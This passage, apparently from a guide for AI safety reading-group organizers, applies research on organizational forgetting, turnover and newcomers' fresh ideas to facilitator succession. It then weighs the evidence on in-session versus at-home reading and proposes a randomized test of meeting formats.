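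Researchers need to know who did each piece of work to separate the effects of departures from those of lack of practice. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) had this information for ambulance companies in Mississippi. They measured how long it took to get injured patients to a hospital, and counted how many similar calls each paramedic and company had handled before. The companies kept about 70% of their experience from one quarter to the next, which leaves roughly 25% after a year. Turnover accounted for about twice as much of the loss as the fading of individual paramedics' skills.

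In the version of their model with the most controls, a company kept 77% of its current staff's experience each quarter but only 37% of the experience of people who had left. At those rates, 35% and 2% would remain after a year. If a campus group lost experience at the same rates, almost nothing its graduates had learned would still help it a year later.

| Share kept each year | Left after three years | The most a group can build up |
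|---|---|---|
| 24% (ambulance companies) | 1.4% | 1.3 years' worth of experience |
| 50% | 12.5% | 2 years' worth |
| 80% | 51% | 5 years' worth |

A fellowship should do better than the paramedics in the first row, because a facilitator has a week to prepare and can read last year's notes. Paramedics have to work fast, and earlier research found that people lose speed sooner than accuracy. Much of what makes a paramedic fast, such as knowing the roads and recognizing an injury at a glance, is also hard to write down.

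Paramedics' own skills do fade, though, and facilitators' skills may too. A student who facilitates only in autumn goes about nine months without practice before the next course, and may be less ready than the group assumes. David and Brachet mention shorter breaks and refreshers as ways to slow the loss. A returning facilitator could stand in for a session or two in spring and join the new facilitators' role-play in September.

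### Who stays, and who arrives

Forgetting may also depend on whether somebody who understands the whole process is still there. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes research on two aircraft, the MD-80 and Lockheed's L-1011, whose assembly workers went on strike. Supervisors and managers took over production-line work. Costs rose a little around the strikes but soon returned to normal. This loss is much smaller than the ambulance companies', perhaps because the managers knew how to build the planes and the workers came back.

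A campus group could have the same protection if one experienced organizer stayed while most of its facilitators changed. It would be in much more trouble if the organizer and facilitators all graduated in the same summer. It therefore makes sense to consider graduation dates when choosing the next leaders so that everyone doesn't leave at once, even if that means giving a major role to a slightly less experienced second-year.

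A group's average experience can also fall when the group grows. López and Suñé studied a company that cut up salted codfish with mechanical saws. About three permanent workers did the cutting for part of the year, and at busy times the company brought in more people, including temporary workers, for a total of six to ten. López and Suñé attribute a fall in productivity to the workers' lower average experience, even though the experienced ones hadn't left. New workers were slow partly because they were afraid of the saw, and that part of the explanation doesn't apply to reading groups.

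The same arithmetic applies to facilitators. If four people who have each led three cohorts recruit four beginners, average experience falls from three cohorts to one and a half, even though no one has graduated. An organizer who sees worse feedback that year might blame the previous year's departures when the cause is growth. Unlike a group that has lost its experienced facilitators, this group can pair each beginner with an experienced one.

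### When turnover helps

New people can also correct a group's mistakes. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), James March simulated an organization with a set of official beliefs, some right and some wrong. In each round, members adopted some of the official beliefs, and the organization changed its official beliefs to match those of members whose beliefs were more accurate. Eventually everyone agreed and learning stopped, even if some of their shared beliefs were wrong.

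March then had some members leave in each round and replaced them with newcomers whose beliefs were random. The newcomers knew less on average than the people who left, but they were sometimes right where the official beliefs were wrong, so the organization could keep learning. Moderate turnover made the official beliefs more accurate when members adopted them quickly. When members adopted them slowly, their own beliefs still varied enough for the organization to learn from, and turnover did more harm than good.

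Campus groups have some reason to think they are in the first situation. A new facilitator often gets the session plans a week before term and follows them, much as the Oxford leader followed an inherited plan without examining it closely. But a round of the simulation doesn't correspond to a term or a year, so groups can't use it to work out how much turnover is too much. Most groups already lose people faster than they would like, and few need more turnover to get new ideas.

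The benefit also depends on the organization changing its beliefs when a newcomer is right, which in a campus group means asking newcomers what they've noticed. A first-time facilitator may notice in week two that a reading makes no sense without one from week five, but not mention it because they assume the people who wrote the plan had a reason. If an organizer asks every new facilitator after the third session what they would change, the group can learn from them before they get used to the course.

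### Reading during the session

Organizers have disagreed for years about whether participants should read at home or during the meeting. The history of this practice may show whether AI safety groups themselves forget what they have learned.

In 2022, the organizers of HAIST and MAIA recommended that participants do the reading during meetings. They thought participants understood the material much better this way, perhaps because they weren't rushing to finish it beforehand, and discussed it better because it was fresh in their minds. The organizers saw no sign that longer meetings tired participants out, as some people worry, and thought that switching between reading and talking helped people stay alert. They planned to publish their version of the course, with nine two-hour meetings, for other groups to use.

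At an organizers' workshop in August 2024, nine people agreed that groups should do the readings in session, two disagreed, and nobody asked to discuss it further. But the organizers who wrote up the results found that many groups, perhaps most, still assigned the readings as homework. UBC's group had participants read in session that autumn. In 2026, Georgia Tech's organizers reported that their fellowships often suffered because people didn't do the readings. They were considering moving the reading back into longer sessions, as other organizers had recommended.

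This could be a case of forgetting. The word "back" suggests that Georgia Tech's group had once done the readings in session, stopped, and then rediscovered the problem that in-session reading solves. If the people who knew the reason for the practice had graduated, their successors may have seen only how much time it took.

But the advice was never lost. Harvard's and MIT's organizers had published it, organizers had voted for it, and Georgia Tech's organizers knew that others recommended it. Georgia Tech's group also hasn't said when or why it stopped, so it may have stopped deliberately.

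There are practical reasons to assign the reading as homework. If a group keeps its meetings at 90 minutes and spends an hour reading, only half an hour is left for discussion. Georgia Tech's group ran 96 sessions in 2024–25, so adding an hour of reading to each while keeping its 90 minutes of discussion would have required another 96 hours of room and facilitator time. Some students can't spare two and a half hours on one evening. In 2025–26, many of the group's fellows took the course online, where there is no free dinner or printed reading and people may find it odd to read in silence on a video call.

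Homework also seems to work in some places. An organizer at the University of Buenos Aires reported that most participants did the reading before class, though almost nobody did the exercises. The group now splits at the start of each session, so that people who did the work discuss open questions while the others get a short summary. Such a group would gain less from reading in session than one where many people arrive unprepared.

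It is also unclear how much in-session reading helped at Harvard and MIT, since the groups there also had longer meetings, free food and expert facilitators.

The amount of reading may have changed too. In summer 2021, AGI Safety Fundamentals assigned about two hours of reading and held an hour and a half of discussion each week, or 24.5 hours over seven weeks. The ten two-hour meetings at Harvard and MIT took 20 hours, including all the reading. Participants may have understood the readings better partly because the organizers assigned less each week.

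The 2024 vote doesn't settle this. Before the workshop, the organizers asked groups to write separate accounts of what worked for them, so that they wouldn't repeat each other's opinions. But the recommendation had been public for almost two years by then, and some of the nine people who agreed may have got the idea from Harvard.

A group with six or more cohorts could find out more by trying different formats at once. The Harvard and MIT organizers sometimes gave different readings to different cohorts to see which worked better, and a group could do the same with where people read. It could draw lots to divide its cohorts among three formats:

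- an hour of reading in the meeting, then an hour of discussion
- reading at home, then an hour of discussion
- reading at home, then two hours of discussion

Comparing the first two formats would show whether reading in the meeting helps when discussion time is equal, and comparing the first and third would show whether reading is a better use of the extra hour than more discussion. With two cohorts in each format, one talkative participant or bad room could decide the result, so several groups would have to run the same test and combine their data. They could count attendance at the last session and ask participants in every format the same few questions about the readings.
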